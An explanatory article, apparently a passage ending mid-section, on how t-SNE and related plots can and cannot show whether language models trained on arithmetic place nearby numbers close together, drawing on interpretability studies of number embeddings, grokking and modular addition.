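# Using t-SNE plots to judge whether arithmetic-trained language models represent nearby numbers as related

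## The question and the background it needs

A language model turns each number it reads into one or more vectors, which are long lists of coordinates, and does arithmetic with them. If a model has learned to add and its vector for 57 is closer to its vector for 58 than to its vector for 12, it may represent nearby numbers as related. One way to look for this pattern is to make a t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) plot, a two-dimensional picture designed to keep each vector's nearest neighbours close to it.

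The question is complicated because a model has many vectors for a single number, such as 57, and because numbers can be neighbours in several senses, some of which have little to do with size.

### One sum, followed through a model

GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters and 28 layers, first splits a prompt into tokens, the units it reads. It has a single token for every whole number up to 361, so it reads "57 + 12 =" as four tokens. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives the limit as 557 for Pythia-6.9B and 999 for Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so it reads 57 as a 5 followed by a 7. For numbers that span several tokens, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) uses the vector at the last digit, though other choices are possible.

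The model starts by looking up each token's row in a table. For a number token, this row is the number embedding. In GPT-J, it has 4,096 learned coordinates, which are the same for 57 in every sentence.

Each layer then changes the vector by adding the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token position at a time. In symbols, h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l), where h(l) is the hidden state (the vector at one token position after layer l), a(l) is the attention output, and m(l) is the MLP output.

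Kantamneni and Tegmark traced which parts of GPT-J perform addition. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves information about 57 and 12 to the position of the equals sign. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine this information into a representation of the sum, 69. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 then turn that representation into a prediction.

The prediction comes from the output weights, a matrix with one row for each token the model could produce. The model multiplies the last hidden state at the equals sign by every row and predicts the token with the highest score, which should be 69. So 57 has a row in this matrix as well, which the model uses to score 57 as a possible answer. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) includes a t-SNE plot for modular addition, which wraps round at a fixed number as hours do on a clock. The plot shows rows of this output matrix, not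 embeddings.

"The vector for 57" can therefore mean the embedding, the output row, or a hidden state at some layer and position, and these need not agree. Position matters a good deal. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Llama-3-8B was altered so that tokens could not use information from one another for almost half of its layers, and the last token could then attend to earlier tokens in just two layers. The model still solved nearly all the three-number sums it had solved before. An early hidden state at the equals sign may thus contain no information about the operands that the model needs for the answer, and a plot of such states could look shapeless even if the model adds perfectly well.

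### Why closeness is not given in advance

Before training, the embedding table holds random numbers. In a space of 4,096 coordinates, random vectors are all about equally far apart. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the distance varies by only about 1 per cent from pair to pair. In an untrained model, the vector for 57 is therefore about as far from the vector for 58 as from the vector for 12.

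The token also gives no hint of the number's value. A human reader can see the digits 5 and 7 in 57, but a model with one token for 57 gets only an arbitrary symbol. Power and colleagues point out that if every number is an abstract symbol, a network cannot distinguish addition that wraps at 96 from multiplication of the numbers 1 to 96 that wraps at 97, because the two tables are identical up to a renaming of the symbols. Repeated multiplication by 5 produces all 96 numbers before it returns to 1, so 1, 5, 25 and 28 can correspond in the multiplication table to 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the addition table. Whatever closeness such a network learns comes from the equations it trains on, and for multiplication the neighbour of 5 may well be 25.

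Ordinary text offers other clues, since 57 and 58 appear in similar sentences. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained probes, small models that read a quantity from a vector, to recover a number's value from its embedding. Probes trained on random vectors could not recover the values of numbers held out of training. Word vectors learned from text did encode magnitude for numbers up to 1,000, although nobody had trained them on magnitude. However, an untrained network that builds each number's vector from its written characters also did surprisingly well, because similar strings produce similar vectors. The arbitrary start applies to models that treat each number as a single symbol.

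*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) lists properties that a number encoding should have by construction rather than acquire through training, including a geometry that reflects numeric order and distance.

### Three kinds of model

Researchers have studied number vectors in three kinds of model. The first kind is trained only on arithmetic. These networks are usually small. The one in *Grokking* had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. The second kind is a general language model that researchers then fine-tune, or train further, on sums. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and it reached 99.74% accuracy on additions that were not in its training data. The third kind is a general model whose only training on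 arithmetic came from ordinary text. With no further training, GPT-J gets 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

Results from one kind of model may not hold for another. Zhou and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by training GPT-2-XL on the same addition task from a random start. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. Its embeddings lacked the regular waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, that they found in the pretrained model. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 53.95% from a random start, but 100% when they gave it the pretrained embeddings and froze them. So a plot of a fine-tuned model's numbers probably shows largely what the model learned from text before fine-tuning.

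Models trained only on addition do not all learn the same embedding structure. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 300-million-parameter networks from a random start on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into chunks of up to three. The embeddings had the same periodic structure under two different training algorithms. With numbers of up to three digits, where each operand and each sum is a single token, the structure changed with the algorithm and the random seed, and one run never learned to generalise. A plot from a single run in the three-digit setting is therefore little evidence about anything beyond that run.

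### Five layouts that training could produce

The literature describes at least five ways training might organize the vectors, and "nearby values are related" means something different in each.

The simplest arrangement is an evenly spaced number line, where the distance between two numbers is proportional to their difference. There, 57 is one step from 58 and 45 steps from 12. Kantamneni and Tegmark found something like this in GPT-J. For the numbers 0 to 99, its early hidden states vary most along one direction, and position along that direction changes roughly linearly with the number's value.

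A line may also compress large numbers, so that the distance between two numbers depends on their ratio. Then 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced, and the gap between 57 and 58 is about a fortieth of the gap between 1 and 2. Nearby values are still related, but large neighbours are more alike than small ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared logarithmic and even spacing on 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. In the Llama model's best layers, logarithmic spacing explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distance between hidden states, against 14 to 32% for even spacing. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a probe can also read the logarithm of a number from Mistral 7B's hidden states, though much less precisely for numbers in real scientific papers than for synthetic ones.

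The evidence for compression is mixed. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, projected hidden states onto a single line with PCA (principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation). The projection preserved the order of the numbers almost perfectly in LLaMA-2-7B, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but poorly in LLaMA-3.1-8B, at 0.41. In Mistral 7B, numbers scored 0.96 and a control set of random letter strings of matching length scored 0.89, so some of the apparent number line there could come from string length alone.

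Numbers could instead lie on a circle, with positions repeating after a fixed period. With a period of 10, the numbers 57 and 67 share a position, and 58 is a tenth of a turn away. Numbers are then close if they have similar remainders when divided by 10, regardless of their size. If the period covers the whole range, as it can in modular addition, consecutive numbers sit side by side and the largest number sits next to 0. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) reports wave-like patterns in the embeddings of most of the open models examined. A probe built from sine and cosine waves recovered exact values from most of these models with near-perfect accuracy. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, which adds almost without error but shows little of the pattern.

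In a digit code, the model stores units, tens and hundreds separately. If each digit has its own circle, 833 is as close to 933 as it is to 834, because each change moves one digit by one step. Levy and Geva got this idea from Llama 3 8B's mistakes. When the right answer to a long sum was 833, the model was more likely to produce 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Their probes recovered all the digits of an unseen number about 91% of the time in that model, while a probe that read the whole value from one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

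The last candidate is similarity of spelling, measured by edit distance, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into another. For example, 100 is one edit from 1000 and three edits from 99. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Compressed numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21%, and the two together 73%. These ratings come from the models' output and are not distances between vectors, but the team could also read both kinds of distance from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B.

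The opening question is a poor test because its answer is the same for all five layouts, but other triplets distinguish them. The table assumes a circle of period 10 and a digit code with circles of equal size.

| Layout | Closer to 57: 58 or 12? | Closer to 59: 60 or 19? | Closer to 30: 10 or 60? | Closer to 57: 52 or 68? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even line | 58 | 60 | 10 | 52 |
| Compressed line | 58 | 60 | 60 | 52 |
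| Circle | 58 | 19 | tie | 68 |
| Digit code | 58 | 60 | 10 | 68 |
| Spelling | 58 | 19 | tie | 52 |

Real models seem to mix these. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a helix, a line combined with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) fitted several shapes to hidden states at the equals sign in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. Wherever the evidence clearly favoured one shape, that shape was either a helix whose radius changes with the value or a torus, the product of two circles. In a mixture, 57 can be close to 58 along one set of directions and close to 67 along another, and the overall distance depends on which set is larger.

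People draw plots because nobody can read thousands of coordinates for hundreds of numbers. A plot can also reveal an arrangement that nobody had thought to test for. For example, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, saw the numbers 1 to 9 in order within each task's cluster in t-SNE plots of two language models. A plot can suggest which layout to test, but the test requires distances between the original vectors.

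## From number vectors to a two-dimensional plot

A t-SNE plot depends on which vectors we plot and how we measure the distance between them, and on the settings the algorithm uses to turn those distances into positions on the page. The choice of vectors comes first because no algorithm setting can reveal a relation that the vectors lack.

### Choosing the vectors

Input embeddings are the simplest choice because they need no prompt. The Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models that Kadlčík and colleagues examined have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so a plot of their number embeddings has 1,000 points. The rows of the output weights need no prompt either, and numbers with similar rows get similar scores as answers.

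Extracting a hidden state for a number requires choosing a prompt, a layer and a token position. In a model such as GPT-J, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "57 + 12 =" the hidden state at 57 is the same whatever number follows, but the hidden state at the equals sign depends on both operands. The 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 give 10,000 vectors at the equals sign, and whoever draws the plot must decide whether each point represents the first operand, the second or the total.

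Averaging these vectors down to one per number can create closeness that was not there. Suppose the model gave every total its own random vector, unrelated to the others. If we averaged the equals-sign vectors for 57 plus each number from 0 to 99, and did the same for 58, the two averages would nearly coincide because they share 99 of their 100 totals. The averages for 57 and 12 share only 55 totals, so 57 would be almost seven times closer to 58 than to 12. Averaging over differently worded prompts that contain the same sum is safer, since it removes only the effect of the wording. Averaging all sums with the same total avoids the overlap but hides other differences. For 72, it merges 60 + 12, which needs no carry, with 35 + 37, which does.

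For numbers that span several tokens, the vector at the last digit is a reasonable choice, because attention can bring in information from the earlier digits by that point. Averaging the embeddings of the separate digits works badly, since 57 and 75 get the same vector. A third option is to study one digit of the answer at a time.

Context can also change which numbers count as neighbours. *LUNA* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gave RoBERTa, a text-reading model from 2019, an extra vector for each number, built from the number's characters. The paper includes t-SNE plots of several layers as the model read a question about a financial report. In layer 8, the extra vectors for 2.0, 6.0 and 10.0 were close together. In the last layer, 2018 and 2019 were near "Year" and "May", while 2,025 and 2,082 were near the dollar sign and "Expense". The numbers 2019 and 2,025 differ by only six, but one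 was a date and the other a sum of money. The plots cover a single input, so they don't show how common this problem is.

### The same position at two layers

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, show how much the plot can depend on the layer. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, 800 additions of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. They took the hidden state at the equals sign, projected it with PCA and coloured each point by the hundreds digit of the correct total. The colours were mixed at layer 15 but formed clusters arranged roughly in a circle at layer 25.

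The vectors behind the layer-15 plot can still contain numerical information. At layer 5, probes could read each digit of both operands with 88 to 100% accuracy. Probes for the first digit of the answer levelled off at about 92% only in the last four or five layers. A plot coloured by the answer will therefore look shapeless at a layer where the model has represented the operands but not yet computed the answer.

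The circular arrangement in this plot covers only the hundreds digits 2 to 9, because two three-digit numbers add up to at least 200. The plot therefore cannot show whether 9 sits beside 0, as it would on a full circle of digits.

### Digits, column sums and carries

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, examined the positions where a model writes its answer. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, has one token per digit and writes totals from left to right. They gave it 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers and, for each one, took the final-layer hidden state from which it predicts the fifth digit.

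At such a point, the model has to combine the sum of the hundreds digits with the carry from the lower columns. In the smaller sum 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5. The tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, which together carry 1 into the hundreds column, so the first digit of the answer is 6.

The team plotted the vectors with UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), a relative of t-SNE. The points formed ten groups, one for each digit the model could write, and each group contained three strands, one for each possible carry (0, 1 or 2). A 6 made from a column sum of 5 and a carry of 1 was therefore separate from a 6 made from a column sum of 6 and no carry. The strands also linked neighbouring groups. For example, with a column sum of 5, carries of 0, 1 and 2 lead from the group for 5 to the groups for 6 and 7. Most wrong answers lay in the gaps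 between groups, and 93% of the errors at this digit were off by one.

Position along a strand followed a continuous quantity. In the small example, this quantity is the contribution of the two lower columns measured in hundreds, 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and its whole-number part, 1, is the carry. Errors were most frequent when the quantity was close to a whole number, where a slight miscalculation would change the carry.

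Wen and colleagues found the same ordering both in the plot and in the distances between the original 2,560-coordinate vectors. They also pushed hidden states along one strand, which changed the model's top-ranked digit. In four examples, two wrong answers near a boundary flipped after pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3, while two secure correct answers needed about 0.5.

Closeness in this plot reflects digits and steps of a calculation. It does not measure the size of whole numbers, so the plot cannot show whether the model represents 57 as near 58. Two totals that differ by billions can be neighbours if they have the same fifth digit and the same carry into it. The layer matters here too, since probes on Qwen3-4B read the digits at close to chance level until layer 24 of 36. The choice of sums also affects the plot. The team selected problems so that the three carries were equally common at the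 fifth digit, so the relative thickness of the strands is not a finding about the model.

### Measuring distance before plotting

t-SNE starts from distances in the full space, the original space with all its coordinates. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine distance, which Wen and colleagues used, depends only on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths.

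Euclidean and cosine distance can give completely different results for a number line. If the vector for each positive number n were n times one fixed vector, Euclidean distance would give an evenly spaced line, but the cosine distance between every pair would be zero because all the vectors point the same way. If all vectors have the same length, however, the two measures rank neighbours identically. Subtracting the average vector from every point leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can change cosine distances a great deal, so anyone presenting a plot that uses cosine distance should state whether they did this.

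Many people also run PCA before t-SNE. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008), which introduced t-SNE, used PCA to reduce every data set to 30 dimensions to save time and suppress noise. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) warns that this step can affect the result, especially when it discards much of the variance. For number vectors, PCA could remove a small circle that encodes the last digit.

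### From distances to neighbour probabilities

t-SNE first turns the distances from each point into probabilities. For points i and j at distance d(i,j), the formula is

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σ(i)²) / Σ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σ(i)²),

where the sum runs over every point k other than i. The top line is a bell curve centred on point i, which falls quickly as distance grows. The bandwidth σ(i) sets the curve's width. The bottom line scales the values so that they add up to 1. One can read p(j|i) as the chance of drawing j when picking a neighbour for i at random, with close points far more likely than distant ones.

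In a small example, four points lie on a line at 1, 2, 3 and 9, and the bandwidth is 1. The points at 1 and 3 are each one unit from 2, so the bell curve gives each a value of exp(−0.5), or about 0.607. The point at 9 is seven units away and gets exp(−24.5), or about 0.00000000002. After scaling, 1 and 3 each have a probability of about one half, and 9 has almost none. Moving the point at 9 to 20 lowers its probability to about 4 in 10⁷¹, but the row of probabilities for 2 stays almost the same.

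A single bandwidth would suit some points badly, because some have close neighbours and others do not. t-SNE therefore searches for a separate bandwidth for each point, using the perplexity, a number that the user chooses. The perplexity of a row of probabilities is 2 to the power H, where

H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i).

H is the entropy of the row, which measures how evenly the row spreads its probability. A row split equally among k neighbours has perplexity k, so perplexity acts as a smooth count of neighbours. Perplexity rises with the bandwidth, so the algorithm can widen the curve when perplexity is too low and narrow it when too high, until it reaches the chosen value.

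Now set the perplexity to 2. The row for 2 already meets this at a bandwidth of 1. The row for 9 does not, since almost all its probability falls on 3. The search widens the curve until the row has the equivalent of two neighbours:

| Point | Bandwidth | Chance of picking 1 | Chance of picking 2 | Chance of picking 3 | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9, before the search | 1 | below 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.9985 | 1.01 |
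| 9, after the search | 2.26 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 2 |
| 20 in place of 9, after the search | 3.66 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 2 |

t-SNE assigns near neighbours to the isolated point even though no other point is close to it. These neighbours and their probabilities are practically the same whether the point sits at 9 or at 20.

So far the probabilities run in one direction only. From 9, the point 3 is the likeliest pick, but from 3 the point 9 has a probability of only 0.004. t-SNE combines the two directions into one weight per pair:

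p(i,j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n,

where n is the number of points. In the example, the pair 3 and 9 gets (0.004 + 0.743) / 8, or 0.093. The pair 1 and 3 gets 0.103. The two weights are almost equal, though one pair is six steps apart and the other two. Replacing 9 by 20 leaves the first weight at 0.093. van der Maaten and Hinton designed this step for outliers. If an outlier's weights were all close to zero, its place on the page would hardly affect the result, and it could end up anywhere.

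### From probabilities to positions

The algorithm now needs a matching set of weights for the points on the page. If y(i) is the position of point i in the plane, then

q(i,j) = (1 + ‖y(i) − y(j)‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖y(k) − y(l)‖²)⁻¹,

where the double bars stand for distance and the sum runs over all pairs of different points. The weight again falls with distance, but along a Student-t curve, which has much heavier tails than the bell curve and gives the method its "t".

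The heavy tails compensate for the lack of room in a plane. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a plane only three can. A plane has too little space around each point for all the points at moderate distances from it, and an earlier version of the method, which used bell curves for both the data and the plot, crowded them together in the middle. With the bell curve exp(−d²), two points must be 1.5 units apart for the value to fall to 0.1, and 2.1 units apart for 0.01. With the Student-t curve, the distances are 3 and almost 10. Moderately dissimilar points therefore end up far apart in the plot, and gaps in the plot exaggerate gaps in the data.

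t-SNE then looks for positions that make the q weights match the p weights. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard comparison of two sets of probabilities:

C = Σ p(i,j) log(p(i,j) / q(i,j)).

The cost C penalises separating true neighbours much more than placing distant points close together. If two true neighbours have p = 0.1 but the plot gives them q = 0.01, the pair adds 0.23 to the cost. If two distant points have p = 0.01 but the plot gives them q = 0.1, the pair's own term is −0.02. This second error raises C only indirectly, because the q weights must add up to 1 and less remains for the true neighbours. Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* that a mismatch goes unpenalised when p is close to zero. This allows t-SNE to distort long distances.

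To reduce the cost, the algorithm moves every point a little at a time, using the gradient, the direction in which the cost rises fastest:

∂C/∂y(i) = 4 Σ (p(i,j) − q(i,j)) (y(i) − y(j)) (1 + ‖y(i) − y(j)‖²)⁻¹.

Each point moves against this direction, as if a spring connected it to every other point. The spring pulls when p is larger than q, which means the pair is too far apart on the page, and pushes when q is larger than p. The final factor weakens the spring as the distance grows.

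van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 such steps. For the first 50 they multiplied every p weight by 4, a device that they call early exaggeration. It draws neighbours into tight clumps with empty space between them, so that whole clumps can move past one another before the layout settles.

The starting positions matter because t-SNE can settle in any of many local minima, layouts that no small movement can improve. The 2008 version started from a tiny random cloud, so two runs on the same vectors could give different pictures. By default, *TSNE* in the Python library scikit-learn starts from a PCA layout and uses perplexity 30, Euclidean distance and an exaggeration of 12. NVIDIA's *TSNE*, which runs on graphics processors, has the same defaults for those three settings but starts from random positions. When numbers run in order across a whole scikit-learn plot, some of that order may come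 from the PCA start. A caption should therefore give the software and the starting layout as well as the perplexity.

The default perplexity is also rather coarse for judging adjacent numbers. Suppose the numbers 0 to 99 lie on an evenly spaced line. At perplexity 5, the row for 57 gives 58 a probability of 0.31 and 60 a probability of 0.04. At perplexity 30, the values are 0.056 and 0.052, so 58 counts for hardly more than 60, which is three times as far from 57. Perplexity cannot exceed the number of other points, which rules out 30 for a plot of the ten digits.

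### What remains on the page

Near neighbours mostly survive: if 58 lies beside 57 in the plot, the two are probably close in the full space.

t-SNE largely fails to preserve long distances, as the move from 9 to 20 showed. If the numbers below 100 and those above 900 form two clumps, the width of the gap between them can't be used to estimate how far apart they are in the full space.

t-SNE also loses differences in density, because it sets a separate bandwidth for each point. On a compressed number line, 957 and 958 are much closer together than 57 and 58. The search gives 957 a correspondingly narrower curve, so its row of probabilities is almost the same as on an even line. t-SNE therefore treats a compressed line almost the same as an even one, except among the smallest numbers.

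The axes have no meaning either. The q weights depend only on distances between points in the plot, so rotating or flipping the whole plot doesn't change the quantity t-SNE minimizes. Numbers that increase from left to right in one run may increase from top to bottom in the next. de Bodt and colleagues advise leaving out axis labels and tick marks and using the same scale on both axes.

t-SNE can preserve a closed loop. Van der Maaten and Hinton plotted photographs of 20 objects, each from 72 angles, and many of the objects appeared as rings. When an object looked similar from the front and the back, t-SNE bent its ring so that those two views lay near each other. A circle of last digits could bend in a similar way if the model also has a strong circle of period 5, since 2 and 7 would then be alike.

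Colour lets a reader connect these shapes with numbers. It does not affect the layout, so a researcher can colour the same plot by value, last digit or carry. An arrangement that looks random under one colouring may show a clear pattern under another.

### How PCA, multidimensional scaling and UMAP differ

Most published pictures of number vectors come from methods other than t-SNE, and the same shape can mean different things depending on the method. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places points so that the distances in the plot match the distances between the original vectors as closely as possible. UMAP, like t-SNE, works from near neighbours, but it pulls them together more strongly.

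| Method | What it preserves | What one can read from the plot | Main risk with number vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | As much variance as a flat projection can hold | Position along each axis, and the share of variance it covers | Numbers that differ only in other directions overlap |
| Metric MDS | All pairwise distances, large and small | Approximate distances | Little structure appears if all distances are similar |
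| t-SNE | Near neighbours | Which numbers lie near one another | A continuous line may break into pieces |
| UMAP | Near neighbours, with stronger attraction | Which numbers lie near one another | Groups look tighter and more separate than they are |

de Bodt and colleagues compared these methods on four data sets of text, cells and human genomes. t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and MDS best preserved distances overall. One data set is a useful warning for anyone looking for a number line. It contained 20,300 cells from brain tissue at different stages of growth, and two methods designed for continuous shapes showed the development as a gradual path. UMAP, and t-SNE even more so, showed separate clusters instead. Calder and colleagues prove, for an idealised one-dimensional case, that layouts with cuts in them can have as low a cost as the smooth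 one.

Wen and colleagues compared UMAP, t-SNE and PCA plots of arithmetic vectors from Qwen3-4B. They scored each plot for trustworthiness, which is high when neighbours in the plot were also neighbours in the full space. UMAP scored 0.995, t-SNE 0.991 and PCA 0.863. The t-SNE plot showed both the groups for the ten digits and the strands for the carries, but the PCA plot showed only the groups, because its two axes covered only 18% of the variance. With four numbers to add, which allows four possible carries, some strands appeared to cross in the two-dimensional UMAP plot. They separated in a three-dimensional version, so the crossings came from the flattening.

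Some plots come from a probe rather than any of these methods. Fu and colleagues trained a circular probe to place each number's embedding on a ring according to its last digit. For the network trained on nine-digit addition, the numbers formed ten clear groups, and the probe classified 84% of the test numbers correctly. For the network trained on three-digit addition, its accuracy was 11%, about the same as guessing. Such a plot can look much like a t-SNE plot, but the probe learns its layout from the correct last digits. Clear groups show that some two-dimensional projection of the embeddings separates the numbers by last digit. A t-SNE plot of the same embeddings would show these groups only if numbers with the same last digit were near neighbours in the full space.

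## Reading plots of models trained only on arithmetic

The t-SNE plot that Power and colleagues published in 2022 is highly ordered, but not in counting order. Their network learned addition modulo 97, in which sums wrap round to 0 after 96, so 57 + 58 = 18. Each number from 0 to 96 was a separate token. The network trained on a random share of the 9,409 possible equations and had to predict the answers to the rest.

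The team ran t-SNE on the 97 rows of the output matrix. They drew a line from each number to the number 8 larger and coloured each point by its number's remainder after division by 8. The lines traced what the team calls a "number line", which closes into a loop.

The structure was easier to see in networks trained with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. In modular arithmetic, the layouts tended to be circles or cylinders, and the networks grouped numbers by various remainders. Power and colleagues called this grouping idiosyncratic and did not explain why the step should be 8 rather than 1.

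### Why the order runs in steps of 8

A simple model accounts for the 8. Suppose the network places each number a on a circle at the angle

θ(a) = 2πka / 97,

where k, the frequency, is a whole number from 1 to 96. Because 97 is prime, the numbers always fill 97 equally spaced places, and k decides which number goes where.

When k = 12, adding 1 to a number moves it 12 places, or about 44.5 degrees, so 57 and 58 are 12 places apart. Adding 8 moves it 12 × 8 = 96 places, one short of a full turn, so numbers that differ by 8 sit side by side. The neighbours of 57 are 49 and 65, and 22 numbers are closer to 57 than 58 is.

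The colours follow from the same model. Going round the circle, we pass 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 96, then 7, 15 and so on up to 95, then the run from 6 to 94. Every number in a run has the same remainder after division by 8, so the circle splits into eight arcs of one colour each. These remainders have no role in addition modulo 97 and appear only because each run goes up in steps of 8. Colouring the same circle by the size of the numbers would show eight sweeps from low to high.

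This idealised illustration uses a single frequency. A trained network usually combines several, and the plot alone does not show which ones Power and colleagues' network used.

Nothing in the task favours k = 1. If we multiply every number by 12 modulo 97, every correct equation stays correct: 3 + 5 = 8 becomes 36 + 60 = 96. The network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in its training data identifies which ones are consecutive. Frequencies k and 97 − k give mirror images of the same circle, which leaves 48 different circles, and consecutive numbers are neighbours on only one of them. If each circle were equally likely to emerge from training, about one single-frequency network in 48 would put 57 beside 58.

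Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, prove a version of this for a simplified model of training, in which the best layout is an evenly spaced circle and any multiplier works equally well. They also trained a small network on addition modulo 97 and plotted its embeddings and output rows with PCA. Both formed circles, but they relabelled the numbers before plotting the embeddings. It is worth checking whether a published circle that reads 0, 1, 2, 3 in order has been relabelled.

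One can look for the step in a new plot by drawing a line from each number n to n + s, for every s from 1 to 48, and checking which s gives the shortest lines. Because this tries 48 values of s, a faint pattern could easily be luck.

Power and colleagues' other t-SNE plot shows the 120 reorderings of five objects, which the network learned to combine. The points formed clusters, and each cluster was a coset, the set that results from combining one reordering with every member of a fixed subgroup. Reorderings, unlike numbers, have no size, so size cannot explain why two of them are close. In both plots, symbols lie close together when they play related roles in the task.

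### When the circle appears

In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues tracked a network's embeddings as it learned addition modulo 53. After 1,000 training steps, the network got every training equation right but only about a tenth of the others, and neither PCA nor t-SNE showed any structure in the embeddings. After 20,000 steps, it got the other equations right too, and the PCA plot showed a circle. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

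A network can answer every sum it was trained on while a plot of its numbers looks like noise. The reverse inference, from a noisy plot to a network that has only memorised its sums, is weaker. Liu and colleagues point out that no method of reducing dimensions is guaranteed to find a structure, so it is hard to show that networks generalise only when they have one. They also projected the untrained embeddings onto the axes that PCA found at the end of training, and some of the structure was already there.

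Accuracy also jumps more suddenly than the network changes internally. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network on 30% of the equations for addition modulo 113. They identified the five frequencies that the finished network used, then checked when during training the network had come to depend on them. After about 1,400 passes through the training data, removing these frequencies increasingly harmed the network's performance on its training equations. Its error on new equations fell sharply only after about 9,400 passes. A plot made between these two points might look unpromising even though much of the mechanism was already in place.

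Weight decay helps to produce a circle rather than a layout in which a plot would show no real neighbours. For 97 unrelated classes, a standard theory predicts that the output rows end up equally far from one another, which takes 96 dimensions, so 57 would be exactly as close to 12 as to 58. Tan and colleagues compare this layout with a circle, which needs only two dimensions but separates the numbers a little less well. In their worked example, the circle adds about 0.24 to the prediction error but scores 13.9, against 96.5 for the equidistant layout, on a measure of complexity that weight decay penalises. A weight decay coefficient of only about 0.003 is then enough to favour the circle. This fits Power and colleagues' remark that weight decay made the structure more apparent.

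Tan and colleagues also argue that the output rows form a circle before the embeddings do. So during training, a plot of output rows like Power and colleagues' could show a clear circle when a plot of embeddings like Liu and colleagues' does not.

### What a network does with its circles

Nanda and colleagues worked out the calculation in their network step by step. The embedding table turns a and b into the sines and cosines of 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113. Attention and the MLP combine these using school trigonometry, for example

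cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

which gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. The output weights then score each candidate answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One frequency is not enough to pick out the correct answer reliably. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, nearly as high as the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one place short of a full turn. Averaging all five frequencies with equal weight lowers that score to 0.28, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 16, reach only 0.52.

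Each frequency also gives the numbers a different set of neighbours:

| Frequency | Angle between consecutive numbers | Difference between neighbours on the circle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 44.6° | 8 |
| 35 | 111.5° | 42 |
| 41 | 130.6° | 11 |
| 42 | 133.8° | 35 |
| 52 | 165.7° | 50 |

The angles suggest that the distance between two embeddings would be a very poor guide to how close the numbers are in size for this network. If the five circles all had radius 1 and the embeddings contained nothing else, the distance between 57 and 58 would be 3.7, compared with 3.2 for a typical pair. The closest pairs would be 2.2 apart, and the numbers in them differ by 16. Consecutive numbers would be among the least similar pairs, even though the network adds almost perfectly.

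The network uses these circles to compute its answers. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the error rose significantly, and it fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five. But the embeddings also contained a sixth strong frequency that the later parts of the network hardly used, and a plot of the embeddings could show a circle for that frequency too.

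In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks whose embeddings form similar circles can add in different ways. They trained two networks on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention that could not vary with the input. In both, the embeddings formed circles when plotted on pairs of principal components.

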